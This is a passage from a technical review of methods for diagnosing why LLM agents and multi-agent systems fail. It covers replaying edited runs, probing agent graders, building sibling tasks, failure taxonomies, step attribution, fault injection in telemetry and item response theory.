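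A fault that appears only with early changes therefore seems to involve the retriever. But the early and late changes differed in size. When adding irrelevant text, the researchers inserted one sentence for every five in a document before chunking, but one sentence per passage after retrieval. They also generated the contradictory statements separately for each point, and for this kind of change the overlap was only 5% to 17%. For typing errors, which they introduced at the same rate at both points, the overlap was 13% to 87%. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the changes rather than from the parts of the system they affected.

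The repairs give some evidence about where the faults lie. If late changes expose faults in the generator, a better generator should fix them. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4 fixed 32.6% of these faults. Retrieving five passages instead of one fixed 32.5% of the faults from early changes. In a third repair, a model chose the best evidence. At least one of the three repairs worked for 43.1% of all the faults, but for only 10.2% on a set of questions about invented people and places. A failed repair doesn't show that the researchers blamed the wrong part, since the stronger generator may have the same weakness.

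Kim and colleagues show which changes make a system fail, but not why it fails on questions it already got wrong. They excluded those questions so that they could attribute each new failure to the change.

### Editing one step and replaying the run

A long run by several agents can go wrong at dozens of steps, and rerunning the whole task may change all of them. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the steps before the suspected one, edited that step and let the agents continue from there.

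They mainly used Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent makes plans and sends instructions to other agents, such as one that browses the web. A language model divided each failed run into separate attempts, named a suspected mistake in each and wrote a corrected instruction or plan. The researchers replayed every edit three times and classified the result:

- Validated: at least two of the three replays succeed.
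- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and get clearly further, by about 20% of the task's milestones.
- Refuted: fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit without getting clearly further.
- Inconclusive: all other cases, typically because the agents did not carry out the edit.

The tasks were research questions from two benchmarks, AssistantBench and GAIA.

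| Tasks | Edits | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Over half of the edits (123 of 234) were inconclusive, with the share ranging from 29% on the easiest tasks to 67% on AssistantBench. In one inconclusive case, the edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link. The agent had no tool for jumping there, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. The replay therefore couldn't test whether the suspected mistake was real.

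This result was still useful because it pointed to a different fault. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the way the agent handled PDF files. Edits to the lead agent's messages could then solve three GAIA cases that had been inconclusive.

The method can show that a diagnosis is wrong. In one case, the suspected mistake was that the web agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. The edit told the agent to open the file, it did so, and the task still failed. However, continued failure doesn't always rule out the suspected mistake. If a run contains two independent mistakes, correcting one may bring no visible progress.

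A validated edit may also have succeeded by luck. If the agents would succeed on 30% of replays without an edit, at least two of three such replays would succeed 22% of the time. This matters most in a second experiment, on a system that solves maths problems, where 49% of the edited replays succeeded. That system had solved 91% of the 2,400 problems on its first try, so some of its failures were probably bad luck. Replaying from the same step without the edit would have shown how much the edits helped. The researchers instead compared their GAIA results with two methods that ask the system to correct itself after it has finished. Neither method fixed any of the 26 failed cases.

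Replaying a failed run with an edit can show whether the edit repairs it, but a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify a single cause. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same run. In one run, the lead agent told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Correcting either agent might have been enough. The researchers also reviewed 29 GAIA failures, for each of which human annotators had named one decisive step, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain.

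### Broken software or a missed path

Some evaluation suites use an agent as the grader. To check whether a website feature works, the agent clicks through the site and reports pass or fail. A fail may mean that the feature is broken or that the agent missed the right button.

A single failed run doesn't show whether the feature is broken or the agent tried the wrong sequence of actions. A feature works if at least one sequence reaches the expected result, so one real success proves that it works. A failed run rules out only the sequence that the agent tried. On one test site, the agent had to check a pause button, but the animation finished before the agent could click it. The button worked once the agent set the animation to repeat forever.

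Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiagEval*, developed a procedure that runs after each fail. A language model reads the trace, suggests what went wrong and chooses a step from which to resume. The procedure then tries up to three probes of the following types:

- Type A tries another way to do the same thing, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click.
- Type B looks for something the agent may not have seen, by scrolling or opening menus.
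- Type C repeats the action under nearly the same conditions, in case the failure was temporary.

The procedure ranks the probes by expected information gain, the entropy rule for choosing tests, with "agent at fault" and "software at fault" as the two possible causes. It stops with a pass as soon as a probe succeeds. Each failed probe raises a score p, which represents the case against the software:

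new p = p / (p + (1 − p)γ)

Here γ is the assumed chance that the probe fails even though the software works. It is 0.6 for type A, 0.5 for type B and 0.4 for type C. The score starts at 0.5, and the procedure stops with a fail when the score reaches 0.7.

With these settings, one failed type C probe raises the score to 0.71, which is high enough to attribute the failure to the software. That seems too hasty, since an agent that misunderstands a page will often make the same mistake twice. On one of the two benchmarks, a plain retry failed for 82% of the working features that the agent had first marked as broken. With γ set to 0.82, a failed probe would raise the score only to 0.55. This comparison is rough because a type C probe resumes partway through the task, while a full retry starts over. Hong and colleagues say that they set these values by hand and that the score is not a calibrated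 probability.

They tested the procedure on 502 cases from WebDevJudge-Unit and 429 from RealDevBench, with up to two rounds of probes. The table shows the verdicts before and after probing. The counts of broken features that passed are calculated from the published totals and accuracies.

| | WebDevJudge-Unit: before | After | RealDevBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working features marked as fail | 114 | 46 | 132 | 50 |
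| Broken features marked as fail | 186 | 160 | 73 | 62 |
| Broken features marked as pass | 37 | 63 | 18 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 81.6% |

The procedure corrected 45.6% to 62.1% of the wrong fails, depending on the benchmark and the number of rounds, while retries corrected 17.5% to 46.2%. Fails also became more trustworthy. On RealDevBench, the share of fails that were for features that were actually broken rose from 36% to 55%.

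The procedure also passed some broken software. It changed 26 of the 186 correct fails to passes on WebDevJudge-Unit and 11 of the 73 on RealDevBench, about one in seven on each. The share of broken features that passed rose from 17% to 28% on WebDevJudge-Unit and from 20% to 32% on RealDevBench. This is a poor tradeoff if shipping a broken feature is much worse than investigating a working one.

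The stopping rule makes such errors likely. A real success proves that a feature works, but an agent has to judge whether each success is real, and every extra probe is another chance to get this wrong. If each probe had a 2.5% chance of a false success, an agent running six probes would wrongly clear 14% of broken features. Retries that stop at the first success have the same weakness. Hong and colleagues compared their procedure with retries only on working features, so their results don't show which method clears more broken features.

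The advantage of probes over retries also varies by benchmark. On WebDevJudge-Unit, one round of probes corrected 45.6% of the wrong fails at $0.123 per case, while two plain retries corrected 28.1% at $0.115. On RealDevBench, one round of probes corrected 47.0% at $0.183, while two retries corrected 46.2% at $0.057.

The ranking rule contributes less than the choice of probes. In 50 cases where at least one selected probe could succeed, the first probe succeeded 66% of the time when the procedure ranked probes by information gain, 58% when it used the language model's suggested order, and 33% when the order was random.

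### New tasks with the same suspected cause

All of these methods repeat the original question or task, but Huang and colleagues designed ProbeAgent to test whether an agent makes the same mistake in new tasks. The method has to build many tasks automatically, so it must check that they are sound before using them.

Each new task goes through two controls. Its reference solution has to pass, and an agent that does nothing has to fail. A separate language model then reviews the task for mismatches between the instruction and the grader. In 1,451 rounds of building, the controls led to 349 rejections, and the reviewer rejected another 638 drafts that had passed both controls. The most common defect, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The controls can't detect this because neither tries a shortcut.

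Some accepted tasks were still faulty. The researchers checked 20 by hand and found that one had a wrong expected answer. Six had either that fault or an unclear output format, for example because the grader required spacing that the instruction didn't specify.

When an agent fails an accepted task, a language model reads the trace and writes an explanation with four parts. For the agent that stops before saving its report, they might be:

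- the mistake: the agent never saved the file
- the point in the task: after it finished the computation
- the trigger, or condition that leads to the mistake: the task requires a file as well as an answer
- the correction: write the file before stopping

ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger and change the subject, the data or the output format. If the original task was to analyse a spreadsheet, a sibling might be to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts each sibling, usually three times, and a language model judges whether the agent made the same mistake. If the mistake appears in any attempt, it counts as a recurrence for that sibling.

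The verdict depends on how many siblings the failure recurs in. The table also gives the results for the 119 explanations the researchers tested, out of 239 they considered.

| Result | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least three siblings, recurrence in two thirds or more | agent behaviour | 20 |
| At least three siblings, recurrence in some but fewer than two thirds | weak | 26 |
| At least three siblings, no recurrence | task-specific | 48 |
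| Fewer than three siblings | unverified | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the agent-behaviour rule. A plausible explanation of one failed run therefore does not reliably predict what the agent will do in similar tasks, at least those that ProbeAgent builds.

### Many causes behind "incomplete"

The researchers ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of 15 models and seven harnesses. They built 347 test environments from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks and collected 1,244 failures. They counted each diagnosed mistake as a failure, so one unsuccessful run can contribute several.

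They also grouped failures with similar explanations and compared the groups with eight fixed categories, using 961 of the failures. The 264 failures in one category, "incomplete", were spread across 163 groups. In some of these failures, the agent planned a call but never made it. In others, it kept researching until the run ended.

The 163 groups do not correspond to 163 separate causes. They contain an average of only 1.6 failures each, and across the whole set of 961 failures the typical group contained just one. The number of groups also depends on how similar two explanations have to be to be grouped together. One analysis of the 961 failures produced 505 groups under the researchers' usual rule, but only 23 without a check that all the members of a group resemble each other, and one of those 23 held 650 failures.

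The groups also rest mostly on untested explanations. In the full collection of 1,244 failures, 161 of the 565 groups had any link to a sibling test, and 33 met the agent-behaviour rule. Two human annotators accepted 90.0% of the group descriptions they saw and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit what happened in the runs, but it does not show that removing the described cause would have led to success.

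### What recurrence can and cannot show

Huang and colleagues call an explanation "task-specific" if the mistake never recurs. That is one possibility, but there are others:

- The explanation was wrong. The siblings kept a condition that had nothing to do with the failure.
- The siblings lost the trigger. A language model has to build a new task around a condition described in a sentence, and it can drift. In one draft of an ordinary test, it turned a question about the history of science into an unrelated coding task.
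- The mistake is real but rare. If an agent makes it on 10% of runs, it will be absent from all nine attempts at three siblings 39% of the time.

Recurrence is stronger evidence, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. If the mistake never recurred but the judge wrongly reported it in 10% of attempts, 18% of explanations would still meet the agent-behaviour rule, given three siblings and three attempts at each. The observed share was 21%. The judge may well be more accurate than this, but Huang and colleagues' human evaluation covered the group descriptions, not these judgements. GPT-5.6 built the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged recurrence, so one misunderstanding could affect every stage.

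A mistake can also recur because the tests are flawed. If the model that builds them tends to write overly strict graders, an agent may break the same unstated rule in several sibling tasks. One of the larger groups contains 11 failures in which the grader rejected work because the agent had left a file in the wrong place. These failures are the agent's fault only if the instructions specified where files could go.

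Even a genuine recurrence doesn't show that the trigger matters, because the siblings all contain it. One of ProbeAgent's descriptions is of an agent that has to deliver a JSON file but keeps researching and never creates it. JSON is a common data format. If the agent makes this mistake in three more tasks that require a JSON file, the format could be the cause. But the agent might neglect every kind of file, or it might run out of time on any long piece of research. Two extra tests would separate these causes:

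| Cause | Long research, JSON file | Long research, text file | Short research, JSON file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent neglects JSON files | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent neglects every kind of file | fail | fail | fail |
| Agent runs out of time on long research | fail | fail | pass |

The developer can't distinguish the three causes using siblings like those in the first column, no matter how many they add. The siblings in each of the other two columns remove one suspected condition.

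Recurrence also can't show whether an agent lacks an ability or just tends not to use it. An agent that can't do a certain calculation will fail every sibling task that requires it, just as an agent that tends to stop early will fail every sibling task that requires a saved file. ProbeAgent already writes a correction for each failure, so the developer could add the correction to half of the attempts at each sibling task and compare the results. If the agent succeeds when reminded to save the file, it already had the ability.

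## Diagnosis from execution records

A failed run leaves more behind than a fail mark. Most harnesses can save the trace, and many also log how long each call took and whether it returned an error. Separating the four causes of the missing report took as many as three extra tests, but a good record of the failed run might have been enough:

| Cause | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| P: the computation is too hard | wrong or abandoned calculations |
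| Q: the agent stops before saving | a finished calculation and no save call |
| R: the environment blocks the write | a save call that returned an error |
| S: the grader checks the wrong path | a successful save to a different path |

An execution record shows only what happened. If it contains no save call, the developer still doesn't know whether the system would have made one if reminded. Records that run to hundreds of steps are also hard to read correctly.

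Researchers have tried two main approaches. One sorts failures into a taxonomy, a fixed list of failure types. The other identifies the component responsible, usually one agent among several, and the step at which it went wrong.

### Fourteen failure patterns

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 patterns in three groups:

- System design: for example, an agent repeats steps, loses the conversation history or doesn't recognise when to stop.
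- Misalignment between agents: for example, an agent drifts off the task or guesses when it should ask for clarification.
- Task verification: for example, an agent stops too early or wrongly concludes that its result is correct.

Cemri and colleagues derived these patterns from more than 1,600 traces of seven multi-agent frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the number at 1,642 and notes that a language model labelled the traces.

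An annotator can mark each pattern as present or absent, so one run yields 14 yes/no answers. These allow up to 16,384 combinations, as many as 14 pass/fail tests, but they are less informative than that number suggests because many patterns occur together and annotators make mistakes.

According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the original validation of MAST compared the language model's labels with those of experts and found 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

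κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, presumably because most patterns are absent from most runs. If the 94% applies to each pattern separately and errors are independent, the model labels all 14 patterns correctly in only about 42% of runs.

People also disagree about causes. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds practised on example runs and then worked independently, using four categories based on MAST. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62. When they chose the earliest point in the run where a repair could act, all three agreed in 74% of cases and at least two agreed in 96%. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several language-model judges also assigned different detailed causes when given the same answers and definitions. Those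 judges saw only the final answer and the correct one, so some of the disagreement may come from a lack of evidence.

A fixed list also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep separate private contexts. Three MAST failure patterns, including loss of conversation history, do not arise in these systems, while some failures, such as never discovering what another agent can do, have no MAST equivalent. An annotator who has to choose from the list may give a failure that isn't on it the nearest label.

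### Patterns in successful and failed runs

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, in which an agent had to investigate IT incidents. They ran the agent with three models and measured success by recall, the share of the correct items that the agent named. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the rates of one pattern, incorrect verification, for the same three models.

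| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Patterns per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |

Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps identify harmless patterns. For example, Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. An agent investigating an outage often has good reason to check the same measurement twice.

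Incorrect verification is harder to interpret. An agent that confidently reports a wrong answer has, almost by definition, checked it badly, regardless of what caused the error. A better check might expose the mistake without correcting it. Sebin and colleagues first call this pattern the most prominent "fatal" flaw, but later list it among the flaws an agent can recover from.

A pattern may also be common in failed runs because failed runs are more often attempts at hard tasks. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran five coding agents, each a combination of harness and model, once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to Python projects. They identified patterns in the 2,500 runs with fixed rules rather than a language model. A "search loop", for instance, is at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test.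 The table shows the percentage of runs that contain each pattern, with difficulty based on how long a person would need for the repair.

| Pattern | Successful | Failed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1 | 56.1 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 67.6 |
| Same file read three times within ten actions | 34.0 | 44.7 | 25.5 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| No test near the end of the run | 63.2 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 63.1 |

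Search loops are 15 percentage points more common in failed runs than in successful ones. But only 5% of the successful runs were on hard tasks, compared with 20% of the failed ones. If search loops depended only on the three levels of difficulty, they would appear in about 43% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones. Even this rough measure of difficulty therefore accounts for about 6 of the 15 points. Some of the rest could come from finer differences in difficulty or from differences between the agents.

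Skipping the final test was slightly more common in successful runs, so seeing it in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. Some associations also change between benchmarks. The pattern of reading a file, making an edit that fails or is later undone, and reading the file again was more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, but more common in successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

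Shu and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing failed runs with successful runs on the same task. This shows where the runs diverged, but agents can also diverge for reasons unrelated to failure. With GPT-5.4, failed runs in one harness chose different files from successful runs in another 95% of the time. The figure was 93% in a wider comparison of the same two harnesses, so the choice of different files is weak evidence about the cause of failure. With Opus 4.6 and a different pair of harnesses, the corresponding figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, which makes file choice a more useful clue in that case.

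### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

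Later results are better but depend heavily on the model and setup. One of the original methods has a language model go through the run step by step. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this method, tested with three different models, found the marked step in 30% to 32% of runs from automatically generated systems and 17% to 21% of runs from hand-built ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports corresponding figures of 11% to 21% and 9% to 16%. In *DeFA* (2026), which combines the two kinds of run, the method found the exact step 22% to 27% of the time and came within three steps about 60% of the time, which may be close enough for a developer who intends to read the surrounding steps.

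Training a model to diagnose failures can improve accuracy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites AgenTracer, in which a trained model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than larger models on Who&When.

The same paper warns that if annotators tend to mark early steps, a method can score well by guessing early without understanding the run. If always naming the second step is right 15% of the time, a method with 20% accuracy beats that guess by only five points. *Structural Baselines* therefore reports accuracy as a gain over guessing by position.

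*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate stage. The system first writes constraints that the run should satisfy. In the airline example, one constraint might be that the agent looks up the booking date before applying the 24-hour rule. The system then checks each step and logs every violation with the evidence. A language model uses the log to choose the critical step and a failure category. The researchers annotated 170 failed runs from 11 task settings and report that their method located the critical step 75% better on average than earlier work. The gain is relative, so an improvement from 20% to 35% would count as 75%.

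The log makes a diagnosis easier to check, since a developer can see whether the agent skipped the lookup. But a violation isn't necessarily the cause of the failure. The agent might have skipped the lookup, still applied the rule correctly by luck, and gone wrong later.

### The first visible error

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error causes the system to fail. Earlier errors do not count if the agents later correct them. The mistake step may also come before the first visible error, because a fault can go unnoticed until it affects something else.

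Large websites consist of many small services that call each other, so a fault in one may first trigger an alarm in another. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs by agents that had to find the source of an outage. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't inspect its measurements. It then went back and blamed the service where the symptom had appeared.

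An agent can also name the right service for the wrong reasons, which a score based only on the final answer would not show. Lu and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0 in which 76.0% of agents identified a correct service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the fault to the symptom.

In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) address the problem by combining many runs instead of looking for the first error in one. They studied systems made of several neural networks, including a railway system in which an object detector finds signs and signals in an image and passes some of them to other networks that classify them. A detector error can be too small to fail the detector's own check and still mislead a classifier, whose mistake is then the first visible error.

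SETA runs the system on an original image and on altered versions, for example with added fog. Each network has a metamorphic check, such as that the label on a sign should stay the same. A run counts as failed if any network breaks its check. The method also counts a network against itself if it runs on only one of the two images. Leaving that case aside, each network's failure contribution is:

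FC = failed runs in which the network breaks its check / all failed runs

Dividing each FC by the sum of them all gives the network's share of the blame.

Suppose 80 runs fail, and the classifier fails its check in all 80 while the detector fails its check in 60 of them. Their contributions are 1.00 and 0.75, so the classifier gets 57% of the blame and the detector 43%. The detector gets a substantial share even if the classifier's mistakes were noticed first. But if the detector caused the classifier's errors in those 60 runs, the classifier still wrongly gets the larger share, because the scores measure how often errors occur together and not what would happen after a repair.

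Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a system that combines the answers of three image classifiers. SETA's estimates of the classifiers' accuracy were within two percentage points of the true values. However, the classifiers don't pass results to each other, so this only tests whether SETA counts errors correctly, not whether it can trace an error to an earlier component.

### Ten known faults in telemetry

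In the studies above, an annotator usually determines the "true" cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead planted the faults in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026). They used five applications, each with three to five agents, that write material such as SQL queries, books and social media posts. For each application, they ran five inputs with each of ten faults and five with no fault, 275 runs in total. They confirmed that each fault had taken effect and removed the markers that would reveal it. The remaining telemetry included the timing, status, inputs and outputs of each call.

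Five language models then read each record and ranked 11 possible answers (the ten faults and "no fault"). Random guessing would rank the right answer first 9% of the time. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters ranked it first for 14% to 19% of the faulty runs, and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro did so for 25%. DeepSeek named both the right fault and the right component in 22% of those runs.

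The table shows the number of runs, out of 25, in which a model's top three answers included the correct fault. The last row shows the number of fault-free runs that the model identified as normal.

| Planted fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Handoff to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | 9 | 11 |
| Handoff takes 15 seconds longer | 13 | 7 |
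| Same tool call repeats | 6 | 2 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | 1 | 0 |
| Tool's output is altered | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail lets a forbidden request through | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | 24 | 22 |

The models did well on the two faults that leave an explicit error message. On the other eight, DeepSeek had the right answer in its top three in 19% of runs and Qwen3-14B in about 22%, both below the 27% expected from three random guesses.

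Some of this failure comes from the models rather than the records. The researchers confirmed the repeated-call fault by checking for at least three calls to the same tool with the same input. The shortened records included a count of identical calls, but DeepSeek still missed the fault in 23 of 25 runs. Giving DeepSeek the full records cost over eight times as much and didn't help. It ranked the right fault first in 22% of runs, compared with 25% with the shortened records.

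Other faults are hard to recognise without knowing what normally happens. A long response, for example, may be an error or just what the task required. The researchers therefore also gave three of the smaller models a normal run of the same input. With it, Qwen3-14B placed context overflows in its top three 55 percentage points more often, and slow tools 35 points more often. Overall, the gain was 11 points for that model and 4 to 5 for the two smaller ones.

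Providing a normal run for comparison didn't help the models detect bypassed guardrails, which they usually classified as "no fault". The record shows that the guardrail approved the request, but an approval looks the same whether or not it was justified. The diagnoser has to know the policy to find this fault. A developer could also send a request that the guardrail must refuse, which would make the result much easier to interpret. The models recognised altered outputs 5 to 15 points less often when they had a normal run, because a plausible wrong answer and a right one can differ in many harmless ways.

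There were only 25 runs of each fault, and individual diagnoses were unstable. When Zhang, Li and colleagues reran DeepSeek, its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Developers should therefore get a second diagnosis of a failed run, even when the first is confident.

### Public outputs and internal records

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, measured how much the choice of records matters. His benchmark uses a small team of agents. Three sources send reports to an aggregator, which makes a decision, and a submitter turns the decision into an action. The team depends on four mechanisms:

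- Routing determines which information reaches which agent.
- Admission determines which reports count as evidence.
- State maintenance keeps shared information up to date.
- Action carries out the decision.

Han ran the team up to the point where one mechanism acts, then continued the run from there in three versions, with the mechanism unchanged, broken, or restored. Doing this for 72 tasks in each of four agent frameworks gave 288 broken runs.

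In one task, two independent reports support the answer BETA with a weight of two each, and two copies of a single news story support DELTA with a weight of three each. A working admission rule counts the copies once, so BETA wins by four to three. In one run, Han broke the rule and the system counted both copies, but the aggregator merged them itself and still answered BETA. In all, 43 of the 72 runs with broken admission gave the right answer. A test that checks only the answer would miss the fault in those runs, but the admission log would reveal it. Records can therefore increase fault coverage as well as help with diagnosis.

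A language model then tried to identify the broken mechanism. It succeeded in 76 of the 288 runs (26.4%) from public outputs, meaning the agents' messages and the final action. It succeeded in 182 (63.2%) with internal records, such as each agent's actual input and the changes to shared memory. The model identified almost nothing except action failures from public outputs. With internal records, it also identified every routing failure but still missed most failures of admission and state maintenance.

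Han also built 64 cases that looked suspicious but had no fault to report, such as a log with a dropped message that the decision didn't need. The model wrongly reported a fault in two of them when given public outputs and in one when given internal records, so the gain didn't come from flagging everything that looked suspicious.

Han gives a precise test for when records are sufficient. Records establish a fault if every complete run that could have produced them breaks the mechanism's rule, and they exclude a fault if none of those runs does. Otherwise the correct verdict is "unknown". Rereading can't distinguish two runs that leave the same records, just as a signature can't distinguish two faults that share it.

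Language models tend to give a definite verdict even when the records are insufficient. When Han gave a model only the records it needed, it identified all 192 faults and raised no false alarms in 192 sound cases. When he removed the decisive records, it still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases. A prompt that spelled out the rules reduced this to 53 of 533, but with that prompt the model returned valid answers for only 78% of the evidence packages. The comparison was inconclusive by the criteria Han had set in advance.

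The records needed for a firm diagnosis are often missing. Han examined 156 traces from a public collection, TraceElephant, and found none that could establish a fault in any of the four mechanisms. Of these, 147 were inconclusive, and the other nine were only enough to rule out a narrow kind of routing failure.

### Recognising the program instead of the fault

Developers can also train a model to diagnose failures using execution records with known faults. The model may then learn to recognize which system produced a record and predict the fault from that.

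Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, collected 5,542 training records from 38 neural-network training programs with planted faults, such as a wrong layer or loss function. A simple classifier used measurements from the first five rounds of training to choose among four kinds of fault. Jahan reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each kind of fault, so guessing would score 0.25.

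The classifier scored 0.469 when its training data included other runs of the same programs, but 0.279 on programs absent from its training data. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score, 0.232 to 0.319, includes chance level.

Further experiments explain most of the difference. Using the same measurements, a classifier correctly identified which of the 38 programs a run came from in 62% of cases, compared with 2.6% by chance. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels within each program, so that they no longer matched the runs. On a version of the task with six kinds of fault, accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, well above the chance level of 0.17. Shuffling kept each program's mix of faults, so a classifier could still guess "layer" by recognising a program whose runs mostly had layer faults.

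Measurements of the loss's curvature at the start of training helped identify runs that would become unstable, even in programs the classifier had not seen. On those programs, adding these measurements raised the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks an unstable run above a stable one, from 0.918 to 0.977. Measurements of the optimiser and the network's activations helped detect gaps between training and validation accuracy in familiar programs, but slightly reduced performance on unseen ones.

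The same problem could affect diagnosers of AI agents, since each harness leaves a distinctive kind of trace. Han found a similar weakness in a model that he had prompted but not trained. He tested whether it kept the same verdict after he removed irrelevant records, which should never change a verdict. With the rules in its prompt, the model kept its verdict in all 287 valid pairs from his benchmark but in only 13 of 28 from a system that someone else had built. Researchers who train or tune a diagnoser should therefore keep whole systems out of the training data, not just individual runs.

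### From an explanation to a repair

People can usually find a plausible explanation for a failure in the execution record, but they may not test it. For example, Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring Gemini-3-Flash to produce evidence from a tool before it ends an investigation. This is a sensible response to incorrect verification, but they don't report trying it on ITBench. They say that in earlier work with MAST, changes to prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as stricter control over when agents stop, improved it by up to 53%.

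Lu and colleagues tested a repair based on their records. They found that agents reached wrong diagnoses by leaving out evidence, misreading it or reasoning without it. They then added a component that ties the agent's claims to evidence and another that verifies its conclusion. On two new benchmarks, this raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent and model, and made the failure patterns less common. This is better evidence about the causes of failure than labels alone, although verification might also correct runs that failed for other reasons.

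Running another test can cost less than reading a record. DeepSeek-v4-pro read the 275 shortened telemetry records for $1.91, or about 0.7 cents each. Yadav's airline conversations cost about 0.3 cents each to run and grade, so two more runs would cost less than one such reading. For short tasks like these, a developer can change the suspected cause and run the task again. When a run takes hours, it makes more sense to read the record first and use the rerun to test the most likely explanation.

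## Statistical models of item-by-item results

Traces and reruns provide evidence about one system at a time. Researchers can also compare many systems using a table with a row for each system, a column for each question, or item, and only a pass or a fail in each cell. If the systems that fail one item also tend to fail certain others, those items may depend on the same ability.

### One ability per system

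Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each system a single number for its ability, θ. Each item has two numbers, a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that a system passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes difficulty as the ability level at which a system passes the item half the time, and discrimination as how sharply the chance of passing changes around that level. If discrimination is 0.5, a system one unit above the item's difficulty passes 62% of the time and a system one unit below it passes 38%. If discrimination is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%.

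*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses a simpler measure of discrimination, the correlation between models' results on one item and their scores on all the others. For one item in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the correlation was 0.84. For two others it was close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on these items. A negative value is a good reason to check the answer key, because a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong.

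Discrimination measures how well an item separates strong systems from weak ones, not how well it separates the causes of failure. For example, an item might require a system to find three figures in a long report and add them. If strong systems can do both and weak systems can do neither, the item discriminates very well, but a fail doesn't show whether the system lacked retrieval or arithmetic.

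A model with a single ability predicts that a system with a higher θ is more likely to pass every item, so it can't represent one system being better at retrieval and another being better at arithmetic. Items that depend on a separate ability may then look like bad items. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the MMLU subjects with the lowest average discrimination were college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics. These items may have been so hard that most systems guessed, or they may measure a mathematical ability that the general scale captures poorly. In the second case, a developer who deleted them would lose items that could reveal a weakness in maths.

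An item's discrimination can also depend on its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of the same maths problems in several languages. The average correlation between items' discrimination in one language and in another was only 0.10.

### Separating retrieval from arithmetic

Cognitive diagnosis models replace the single ability with a list of skills, each of which a system either has or lacks. They rely on a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry of 1 means the item requires the skill.

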